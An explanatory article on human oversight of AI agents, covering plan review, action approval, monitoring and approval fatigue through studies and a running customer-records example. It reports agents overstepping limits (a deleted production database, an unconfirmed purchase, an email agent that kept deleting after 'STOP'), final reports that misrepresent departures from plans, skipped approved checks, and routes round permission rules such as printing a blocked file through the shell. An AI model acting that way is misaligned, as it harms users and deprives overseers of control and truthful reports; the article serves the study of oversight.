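# Human feedback in an AI agent's loop: validating plans, detecting anomalies, criticising attempts and teaching

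## The agent's loop and the points where a person can enter it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools, without a person specifying each step. The tools may be a web browser, a command line or a company's database. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can write text, code and commands. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) therefore describes an agent as a decision-maker in a closed loop and not merely a predictor.

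The agent's loop is the repeated cycle of planning, acting, monitoring, reflecting and learning. People can enter at each stage by approving or rejecting a plan, permitting or refusing a single action, noticing that something odd is happening, saying what is wrong with an attempt, or teaching the agent something it will keep. All of this is usually called "human feedback", although some of it is closer to control. In their survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that human involvement is indispensable because agents produce plausible falsehoods, stall on complicated tasks and sometimes take harmful actions. The difficulties of performing these roles well differ from stage to stage.

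### An example: moving the customer records

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database and delete the duplicates, which staff expect to number about 400. The agent's plan puts the deletion before the backup. One of its commands would drop a whole table, deleting every record in it. During the run, 40,000 records disappear. A test run on a copy of the data merges the records of two people who share an address. After someone explains why that merge was wrong, the company would like the agent to remember the rule about shared addresses next time.

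The case is invented, but similar ones have happened. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live one a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it.

### What a person can see and change at each stage

While the agent is planning, it has a goal, some limits, whatever it has read about the two databases, and a list of intended steps, but no results yet. Everything can still be changed by editing a few lines. In plan validation, a person reviews the plan before the agent starts to carry it out, and approves, edits or rejects it. A reviewer who has handled databases before will see "delete, then back up" and swap the two steps. The reviewer will probably not foresee the dropped table, because the plan may only contain a harmless-sounding step such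 as "clear duplicates from the customer table".

The dangerous command first appears when the agent turns that step into something a database can execute. Action approval is a person's yes or no to one proposed action, given while the agent waits. The person sees the exact command, and refusing it causes only a delay. Approving it may be irreversible, since nobody can restore a dropped table without a backup. The person also sees only that one command, often with little context.

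Once actions have run, a person can look at record counts, error messages and the growing trace, which is a readable record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. Monitoring means comparing these with what ought to be happening. An anomaly is a departure of the agent's behaviour or its results from what was expected, and it may or may not be an error. The missing 40,000 records are an anomaly, even though each command could have looked reasonable on its own. The agent may have treated two records with the same phone number as duplicates, and so also matched every record in which the phone number is blank. Or the staff's guess of 400 may have been wrong because the old database was full of junk. The person who notices the number can stop the rest of the run, and then has to find out which explanation is right. Whether the lost records can be recovered depends on whether the backup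 came first, which was decided much earlier.

Reflection happens after the attempt is over, so a person can read the whole trace and inspect the finished result, but can change only the next attempt at the same task. Here the attempt was a test on a copy, so no customer has lost anything. The record count looks right and nothing has raised an alarm, but the agent has merged a mother and daughter at one address into a single customer. Somebody who knows how households work has to open the merged record and write a critique, a statement of what is wrong with an attempt and often why, because a score of seven out of ten would not help the agent much.

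Learning is a change that outlasts the task, either in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a stored memory the agent consults later. Without it, the critique fixes only this migration, and the agent merges the same two women again in the next one. At this stage, the person decides what the agent should keep and how broadly it should apply. The rule "a shared address does not make a duplicate" is sound for households but may be a poor one for a list of company branches. Since a retained change affects every later task, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend treating each change that a system makes to itself as a repair to a machine. They recommend giving the change a version number and then testing the system again, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold.

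Authors divide the loop into stages differently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses five: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. In the first, the agent takes in observations, and filters check them for malicious input. There is no monitoring stage, and anomaly detection falls under reflection. The paper attaches a check to most stages, such as verifying a plan against its constraints or placing a permission gate in front of a tool, and it presents the scheme as a way to locate risks, not as a required architecture. Separating monitoring from reflection hardly matters for software, but it matters for a person, who can halt the run if they spot the missing records while it is under way but can only repair the damage if they spot them afterwards.

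### Sheridan's supervisor

Engineers were asking what people should do around self-running machines long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired a workshop on the question for the US National Research Council in 1983. The resulting report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), is about supervisory control, in which a person oversees a process through a computer that handles the detail. It deals with aircraft, power plants, undersea vehicles and factory robots. The name "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report summaries of the results back to the supervisor.

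Sheridan and Hennessy describe a supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions. The supervisor plans what the computer should control and when to shut it down, and then instructs the computer. The supervisor next monitors the automatic operation while making small adjustments, intervenes to stop a task or take over by hand, and learns from the experience to plan better. Feedback between monitoring and adjusting is almost immediate. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a moderate delay, and what the supervisor has learned affects the next plan only after a long delay.

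The number of functions varied. A technical report from the same year, Sheridan (1984), *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, changes "instruct" to "teach" and makes discovering that the machine has failed or finished a separate step. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists diagnosing problems separately from monitoring. That last distinction is worth keeping because noticing that 40,000 records are gone takes a different skill from working out that blank phone numbers caused the loss.

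Sheridan's list of the person's tasks no longer matches the machine's loop as it did in 1984, when the supervisor made the plan and the computer carried it out. An AI agent writes its own plan, so the person mostly judges that plan instead of making one. Learning was also the supervisor's job, but now the agent may do some of it.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the five functions to agents in three phases. People plan and teach while they specify the task, monitor and intervene while the agent acts, and learn when they inspect the outcome. They consider the middle phase the weak point because attention drifts during monitoring, and a person who checks every move gives up the autonomy that made the agent worth using. They conclude that much of the supervisor's work has to move to before the agent starts and after it finishes. Their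 argument is philosophical, and the paper has no experiment of its own. They also point out that Sheridan wrote about physical systems with a clear ground truth, such as whether a valve is open or shut. There is no comparable gauge for checking whether two records belong to one customer.

### Waiting for an answer, or carrying on under watch

When an agent must stop until a person answers, the arrangement is usually called "human-in-the-loop". When the agent carries on while the person watches and may step in, it is called "human-on-the-loop". Plan validation and action approval are normally human-in-the-loop, and anomaly detection is normally human-on-the-loop.

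Approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. If the supervisor of the customer migration goes to lunch, an agent that needs permission to drop the table waits until the supervisor returns, while an agent that is only being watched keeps deleting. Requiring approval is therefore safer for actions that nobody can undo, but it takes a lot of the supervisor's time when there are many such actions. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If the researcher had to review each one in real time, she would face a long series of decisions to approve.

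Most practical designs mix the two. Nowaczyk describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. Software checks each proposed command against rules and limits and simulates it before allowing certain reversible actions to go ahead. If a check fails, the agent takes no action and the case goes to a human. The company with the customer records could similarly require its agent to stop and ask before deleting more than 1,000 records. The supervisor would then only watch until the agent reached that limit and had to wait.

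All this assumes that the agent cannot skip the wait. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Pan and colleagues conclude that written operating rules are not enough, and that designers must turn them into permissions and gates that the agent cannot waive.

Critique and teaching usually fit neither arrangement, because the run has ended and the person doesn't have to answer right away. Zou and colleagues call such exchanges asynchronous and consider them suited to problems that need careful thought. In synchronous exchanges, both sides expect a prompt reply.

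### Kinds of feedback, how fine it is, and when it comes

Zou and colleagues sort what people give an agent into four types. Evaluative feedback is a right-or-wrong judgement, a numerical score, or a ranking of one output above another. It is easy to collect in quantity but gives the agent little information about what to change. Corrective feedback is a direct fix, as when the reviewer moves the backup to the top of the plan. It gives the agent far more information but takes more effort from the person. Guidance covers instructions, demonstrations and critiques, so the explanation about shared addresses belongs here. It can convey a complicated aim if the person states it clearly.

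Implicit feedback is what the agent infers from behaviour not intended as a message, such as clicks, purchases or where someone sets a slider. People supply it without extra work, but it is ambiguous. If an employee restores a deleted customer's record by hand, the agent might infer that the deletion was a mistake, that the customer has come back, or that the employee was testing the restore function.

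Feedback of any type can be coarse or fine-grained. Coarse feedback judges a whole output or a whole run. A comment like "The migration went badly" is quick to make, but the agent then has to work out which of several hundred steps was to blame, a difficulty that researchers call credit assignment. Fine-grained feedback identifies a specific part, such as one command or one merged record. This makes debugging easier, but the person has to read closely enough to find the part, and not everyone will. The survey divides users into "informative" ones, who demonstrate, explain or take over some of the work, and "lazy" ones, who offer a rating or a yes or no.

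The remaining distinction is timing. Feedback before the task can prevent serious errors, but the person must think ahead. Feedback during the task lets the agent adapt, if the system alerts the person early enough and gives them a way to respond. Feedback after the task doesn't disrupt the work, but it comes too late to improve the task just completed. Any type of feedback can in principle come at any time and at any level of detail, but in practice each role tends to involve certain combinations. For example, an approval is evaluative, fine-grained and given mid-task, while a critique is guidance and usually comes after the attempt.

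### Alignment and reliability

People give all this feedback to make an agent aligned and to make it reliable, two purposes that are easy to confuse. An agent is aligned if it pursues what the people concerned actually want. It is reliable if it consistently does what it set out to do, whether or not people want that.

The shared address shows that reliability and alignment are separate properties. Suppose an agent follows the rule "one record per address". It runs without errors and produces the same database every time, always with the mother and daughter merged. This agent is reliable but misaligned, because the company wanted one record per person. A second agent is aligned but unreliable if it follows the right rule but loses its connection in three runs out of ten and leaves the new database half full.

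Rabanser and colleagues offer a measure that makes the point in numbers. They split reliability into consistency, robustness to disturbances, predictability, and safety in the narrow sense of limited damage when something fails, and they expressly leave value alignment out. For one part of consistency they run the same task several times, take the share of successes $p$, and compute

$$(2p-1)^2,$$

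which they then average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in ten runs out of ten scores 1, and one that succeeds in five scores 0. An agent that fails all ten also scores 1. By this measure the agent that always merges the two women is perfectly consistent. Being capable does not guarantee reliability either: across 15 models and two benchmarks, the same researchers found that large recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

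*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction by splitting an AI system's error into the square of its bias plus its variance. Bias is the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and the paper links it to misalignment. Variance is the tendency to give different answers on different tries, and the failures it causes look more like industrial accidents. A steady error does not by itself prove a wrong aim, though. The agent may merge households because it misread the request. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would still call such an agent aligned, since his only test in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* is whether the AI "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is its operator. The agent is misaligned on the broader definition given above, but the result for the two customers is the same under both definitions.

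Some definitions of reliability are broader. Nowaczyk's requires consistently achieving "intended outcomes", so it depends on what somebody wants. Pan and colleagues also refer to an intended function, but they distinguish failures in which the loop skipped its own checks or failed to stop from those in which the agent went beyond what it was authorised to do. The dropped table could be either kind of failure. If the agent meant to remove 400 duplicates and wrote the wrong command, it was unreliable. If it removed the old table because it decided the table was no longer needed, that was overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for.

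The remedies differ too. Running the migration ten times on a copy and comparing the results would expose the agent that keeps losing its connection, even if nobody checking knew anything about the customers. But all ten runs would produce the same result for the mother and daughter, so the comparison would miss that fault. To find it, somebody has to know what the company means by a customer and tell the agent.

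## Validating the plan before the agent acts

Someone reviewing the agent's plan for the customer records may be checking three things. The first is feasibility, or whether the agent can carry out the steps in the planned order with the tools it has. A plan that copies records into a table nobody has created yet is not feasible. The second is whether the plan meets the goal. A plan to keep one record per address is feasible but would give the company the wrong list of customers. The third is whether the plan has side effects. A plan might run without errors and produce the right list, but lock the sales staff out of the database for a whole working day.

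A reviewer can approve, edit or reject a plan, but an approval doesn't show what the reviewer checked. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans their coding agents wrote. The practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood the request, but not whether its plan would work. One had received a plan that was impossible because of a restriction on the company's network. The restriction was documented, but deep in another team's wiki.

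### What software can check

Software can do much of the work of checking whether a plan is feasible. Researchers in automated planning describe a task as a set of facts and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which become true after it. A plan checker starts with the initial facts and goes through the actions in order. If a precondition is false, the plan fails. Otherwise the checker updates the facts and continues. After the last action, it compares the facts with the goal. In the "gripper" problems from planning competitions, for example, a robot carries balls between rooms. A plan fails if one step moves the robot from room 1 to room 2 but the previous step left it in room 3.

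A checker applies only the rules people give it. The plan "Delete the duplicates, then back up the table" would pass, because the table still exists after the deletion and can still be backed up. It would fail only if somebody had made an existing backup a precondition of deleting anything. Software can therefore check for side effects too, once a person has thought of them and written them down.

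*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining such checkers with language models. In an "LLM-Modulo" system, a language model drafts a plan and separate programs called critics test it. Hard critics check correctness, including the order of actions, the timeline and the use of resources. Soft critics assess style and preferences, and can be language models because these checks don't need guarantees. A critic can return a simple "try again", a list of everything wrong, or a suggested replacement for part of the plan. A controller combines the objections and sends them back to the model, and this repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan. With a plan checker called VAL as the critic, the share of problems solved in Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, rose to 82% within 15 rounds. It reached only about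 10% when the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, because the model then rarely produced a plausible draft.

In this scheme, an expert helps write the rules once for each domain, and the user helps clarify the goal once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the repeated correcting because it would take too much human time and invite the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. The scores are from 2024 models, and the claim in the paper's title no longer holds, since current agents plan and complete coding tasks that span a database, a server and an interface. The division of labour is still useful because a checker only compares the final facts with the written goal. If that goal were "no two records share an address", the checker would approve merging the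 mother's and daughter's records, so a person still has to judge the goal itself.

People are also not very good at checking whether a plan is valid, which software does well. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for gripper problems, two from each of four planners. When the plans came from GPT-4o and half of them were wrong, participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly. When each plan came with a verdict and an explanation, such as a note that the robot had never moved ball 4, the average rose to 1.76, still short of 2 even though the explanation contained the answer. In another condition, participants chose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan, then judged the new version, and the average fell to 1.38. With so few people the drop may be chance, but the researchers suspect that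 participants assumed a revised plan had been corrected.

### Drafting, editing and approving in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that involves the user in planning. The user types a task, and if it is unclear, the lead agent, called the Orchestrator, first asks a question. It then drafts a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the sub-agent that will do the work. One sub-agent browses the web, for example, and another writes and runs code. The user can edit the steps directly, describe the changes they want, or have the Orchestrator draft the plan again. They can keep revising the plan until they accept it, and no step runs before then.

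During execution, the Orchestrator tracks the current step. At each round, it assesses whether the step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan still works, it gives the next instruction to a sub-agent. If not, it drafts a revised plan and asks the user to approve it.

Mozannar and colleagues give an example of what a person can add by reviewing the plan. A user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear and the plan is feasible, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger. The user can correct that line of the plan in a few seconds, which is much faster than correcting the purchase afterwards.

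The researchers measured the benefit on 162 tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions that have fixed answers and require web browsing, reading files and calculation. They simulated the user with a second language model, which commented on the plan and answered when the agent asked for help. Magentic-UI running on GPT-4o got 30.3% of the tasks right on its own. Its score rose to 42.6% with a simulated user running on a stronger model, o4-mini, and to 51.9% with a simulated user that was no stronger than the agent but had extra information about each task.

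The gain of more than 21 points measures the combined effect of plan validation and other help. The extra information included a human-written plan for the same task, which few real users would have. The simulated user could also help during execution, and it supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to produce one, which happened in 18% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues did not test planning help separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

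A simulated user also cannot show how people review plans. It reads every step of every plan with the same care, whereas a real user may skim because the last five plans were fine or because they want to get on with something else. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real user can step in at any moment, not only when prompted. But the results are a lower bound only if real users pay as much attention as the simulated one did. GAIA also doesn't measure side effects, because an agent answering a question with a fixed answer has little opportunity to break anything.

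The same team watched 12 people use the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices at an aquarium. Participants often edited the plan, usually to add a preference rather than fix a mistake. Some complained that the system did not incorporate their changes. One participant admitted being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them.

### What happened when people edited plans

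*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most direct test with real people. The researchers recruited 248 participants online and gave each six everyday errands to complete in a simulated environment with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. About half could edit the agent's plan before it ran, by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps, and the rest had to accept it unchanged. Within each of these groups, about half could check and correct every action during execution, and the rest saw only the result. This two-by-two design produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

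The researchers picked errands so that three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed. They rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered every requirement with all the necessary details. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

| Errand | Quality of the agent's plan | Average quality where people could edit | Share with calibrated trust, lowest and highest group |
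|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Averaged over the errands, calibrated trust was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, so being able to edit the plan made no difference. The last column of the table shows that participants were trusting nearly everything rather than guessing. Someone who accepts every plan is right about the three good ones and wrong about the three flawed ones, which gives a score of 0.50. He and colleagues attribute this trust to how plausible the plans looked, since even the flawed ones had a clear structure and covered most of the task. One participant wrote, "I mostly left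 the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing improved only the currency plan. The user had asked for two transactions, but the agent had put both into one step. Because this agent turned each step into one action, it would carry out only one of them. Some participants fixed this by splitting the step. Correct results rose from 0% to 10% in one group and 13% in the other, so most people still missed the fault, even though the tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

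Editing made results worse when the plan was already good, most of all on the alarm errand. The agent got that errand right for 95% and 89% of participants in the two groups that could not edit the plan, and for 75% and 82% in the two that could. He et al. do not say what the harmful edits were. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, so they may have removed details the agent needed. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and participants who could edit were less confident in the plans.

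GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the rule of one action per step made the agent unusually fragile. A current agent would probably carry out both currency transactions however the plan grouped them. The participants were also doing someone else's errands for a small fee, with five pence extra for each good plan or correct result. The finding about readers seems more likely to last, because newer models write plans that are at least as fluent. The damage people do to good plans may matter more as agents improve, because more of the plans they review will already be good. Bad plans also still affect newer agents. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent on four language models, with eight variations of the plan. The standard plan helped the agent solve more problems, but the agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

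### Plan review with current agents

Felder and colleagues' interviews suggest that experienced users skim too. Six of the ten practitioners described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the code anyway. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Checking the result more closely than the plan may be sensible for unreleased code, but it would be a poor way to supervise the deletion of customer records.

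The team then built a tool, Waypoint, that makes a plan easier to question. The agent has to list its assumptions and say whether each is based on something it found in the code or is only asserted. It also has to list the sources it could not reach, explain its main decisions, and end each phase with pass-or-fail criteria. The reviewer can comment on any of these or reject an assumption. Sixteen software developers and researchers used Waypoint for one task and their coding agent's ordinary plan mode for another. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running on 2026 models.

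Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. With Waypoint, participants made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6 without it, and 15 requests that corrected or added a requirement, compared with 7. In 7 of the 32 sessions, the participant raised nothing. Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan when they used Waypoint, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan they had just approved. A better-looking review process may therefore make people more confident without improving their understanding.

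Felder and colleagues had the agents carry out all 32 approved plans, and ran the same tasks 16 more times without a plan. All 48 results passed every test of the behaviour the task description asked for, so for tasks of this size the agents did not need a person to check whether the plan would work. The reviewers mostly added what the description had left out. One wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the remaining days displayed. Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *AgentClick*, demonstrate the same use of a plan with their own review tool. The user edits a plan for training an image classifier, adding that the agent should save its progress every ten rounds. They ran no controlled study, so the demonstration shows only that such an edit can reach the agent.

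### Why users reject four plans in ten

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more and often approve single actions by reflex.

A user who rejects a plan has not necessarily found a fault in it. In a plan mode, rejecting the plan is often just how the user continues the conversation. The user may want a shorter plan, may have thought of another feature while reading, or may now see that the request, which the plan followed faithfully, was badly put. Of 54 separate requests that Felder and colleagues' participants made in the ordinary plan modes, 12 concerned how the plan was presented, 11 asked for clarification, and 8 were about managing the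 session. Only 7 corrected or added required behaviour, and another 7 changed how the agent would build it. Participants in the study by He and colleagues also changed plans that had nothing wrong with them.

The 3% is equally hard to interpret, because most single actions are harmless and should be approved. Researchers have to plant faults to measure how well people catch them. Anthropic did that for single commands, in an experiment with 1,053 testers, but has published nothing similar for plans. The rejection rate also varies between products. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a coding system that requires an engineer's approval before it writes any code. Engineers approved 82% of its plans in real use. Neither figure shows how many of the approved plans were bad.

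### When the agent departs from the plan

Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent roughly follows it. Even in He and colleagues' study, where each step became one action, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases that had a top-rated plan. Usually it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured the gap in real work. They started from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, and found 2,646 with both a stated plan and a log of actions. They sorted planned and executed actions into six types, such as reading a file, writing to one or running a command. They then calculated the divergence between a plan $P$ and a log $L$:

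$$1-\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

$|P|$ is the number of planned actions, and LCS is the length of the longest series of them that appears in the log in the same order, even if other actions come in between. Suppose the agent plans to read the database's structure, run a backup, write a migration script and run it. If the agent skips the backup, three of the four planned actions appear in order, and the divergence is $1-3/4=0.25$.

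On average, divergence was 0.357 and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. These numbers could be too low or too high. A backup and a deletion both count as commands, so an agent that ran a deletion instead of a planned backup would score 0, as if it had followed the plan. Many of the plans were also just passing remarks about what the agent would do next, which nobody had approved, so 27.7% is not the rate at which agents break agreements.

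Developers were just as likely to change or remove the agent's code later whether or not the agent had stuck to its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that people draw on plans while acting but are not controlled by them. An agent that finds its plan was based on a mistake should change course. If the disk turns out to be too full for a backup, for example, it should not go on to the deletion just because that is the next step. But the result does not show that departures are safe, because later changes to the code would not reveal a leaked password or a deleted table. Departures are also easy to miss, because the further the work moved from the original plan, the more closely the agents' final reports resembled that plan.

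Agents do not always follow a plan that a developer has approved. *Waypoint* reports how often agents followed requests that developers had added to a plan and then approved. In the ordinary plan modes, the agents followed 11 of 18. Six of the seven failures involved tests, final checks or staged delivery that never took place. One developer had asked for a final comparison of the result with every requirement, but the agent finished without making one. With Waypoint, the agents followed 31 of 33. Those agents were also told to record evidence for each criterion as they worked, which may explain more of the difference than the review did.

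Research agents leave out similar things. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) counts mismatches between the experiments AI agents ran and their plans or finished papers, such as a planned comparison that is missing from the code. The mismatch rate was 17.9% for Claude Code and 33.3% for Kimi Code, which planned the most experiments. In both studies the missing parts included checks, which a cautious reviewer is most likely to have asked for and which cause no error message when left out.

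### Plans too vague to be wrong

An agent can follow an approved plan and still do something the reviewer would never have allowed. The step "clear duplicates from the customer table" could mean removing 400 records or 40,000, and a reviewer who approves it has told the agent almost nothing about which of these the company would accept. A plan is useful to a reviewer to the extent that it rules out bad ways of doing the task, and a vague plan rules out few.

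Kambhampati and colleagues noticed a problem with claims that language models could plan. A wedding plan that lists sensible headings looks complete to someone who doesn't intend to carry it out, and the conflicts between its steps appear only when somebody tries to follow it. Plans in Magentic-UI are short instructions in ordinary language, and Mozannar and colleagues report that the agent often did more within a step than the description implied. Writing the plan as a computer program would leave less room for interpretation, but most users would find it hard to read.

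Adding detail is therefore only a partial answer. One participant in He and colleagues' study already found the plans "far, far too detailed", and several of the practitioners in *Waypoint* would not read a long one. Making a few important points exact and leaving the rest loose seems more promising. For example, the customer plan could state the 1,000-record limit on deletions in one short sentence, and a program can test that limit. But 49 of the 210 criteria in the 16 Waypoint plans, on matters such as visual layout, still needed a person's judgement after the agent had finished.

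### Renewing the approval

An agent can address the worry about abandoned plans by asking the reviewer to approve each revision before acting on it. Magentic-UI already works this way, and Felder and colleagues recommend it. They treat an approval as permission for a particular proposal on its stated terms, so a change in its scope, assumptions or evidence should require a new approval.

The reply works only if something detects the change. In Magentic-UI the Orchestrator decides when a new plan is necessary, but its sub-agents can change their approach within a step without going back to it, so the plan on the screen stays the same while the work departs from it. A separate program could compare the work with the plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a language model that reads an agent's whole trace, finds the original plan, and scores how closely the agent followed it or a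 revised version. That judge works on a finished trace, so designers would have to run something similar during the task to prompt a new approval. A simpler measure is to keep the agent closer to the plan. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that reminding the agent of its plan at intervals could reduce violations and help it solve more problems.

Renewing approval also takes up the reviewer's attention. Three of Mozannar and colleagues' 12 participants found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had asked for the change themselves. If agents drop about a quarter of their planned steps, asking about each one would turn plan validation into a stream of small requests, and Claude Code users already approve 97% of such requests. The company could require a new approval only for changes that affect what the supervisor cared about, such as dropping the backup, and let the agent read the tables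 in a different order without asking.

Even a well-chosen rule for renewals would miss the command that drops the customer table, because the agent could issue it without changing the plan.

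## Approving single actions

A permission request gives the user a last chance to stop an action before the agent takes it. To act, the agent's language model writes a tool call, which is structured text such as a database command with the details filled in. The model cannot run the call itself. A program around it, called the harness, checks the call against a list of rules before running it. The rules allow some calls automatically, such as reading a file in the project, and forbid others. For the rest, the harness pauses and shows the call to the user, who can allow it once, refuse it, or allow all calls of that kind from then on. If the user refuses, the model receives the refusal in place of a result and usually tries another way.

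Action approval resembles plan validation in that the person decides before the agent acts. It also resembles anomaly detection, because a long session can produce hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless, and the person has to notice the one that isn't. Making the agent wait does little good if the person just clicks "yes" to get on with the work.

A dangerous request can also look like sensible work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. To judge either command, a reviewer has to know what the user wanted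 as well as what the command does.

### Telling an agent to ask first

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to," according to the software developer Simon Willison. The agent had worked properly in a test inbox for weeks, according to Fortune (2026). In her real inbox it deleted hundreds of emails. Yue sent messages from her phone, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

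Yue blames the size of the inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, and when a session exceeds the limit, the software replaces earlier material with a shorter version. Yue says this process, called compaction, lost her instruction. Compaction does not obviously explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, since those messages were only minutes old. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent later apologised and saved a "hard rule" to its memory to get explicit approval before acting, but that rule is just another instruction.

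An enforced gate does not depend on the model's memory. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with Yue's case and describes a gate built as a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools. A proxy in front of a mail server would let a deletion through only if the user's rules allowed it or the user approved it.

Agents can sometimes get round a gate as well, because a gate is secure only if it covers every way of causing the effect it is meant to control. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. In 56 of them, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction, either because the model ignored it or because compaction had removed it. In 77, the agent could get past a rule by using the command line.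 For example, a rule may stop the file-reading tool from opening a file of passwords, but the agent can print the same file with a shell command.

### Approval fatigue

Even an approval gate that cannot be bypassed depends on the person who answers the requests. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many routine requests for permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some people avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions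 start in a mode that skips them.

However, 76.6% of the survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people really do this, approval fatigue may not matter much, because they will still pay attention to the most important requests.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them, and published the results in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built workspace. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

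Testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the company had required a tester's approval on top of the automated review, and the testers had behaved the same way, the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943.

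Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomly chose which testers would see a dangerous command late, so those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

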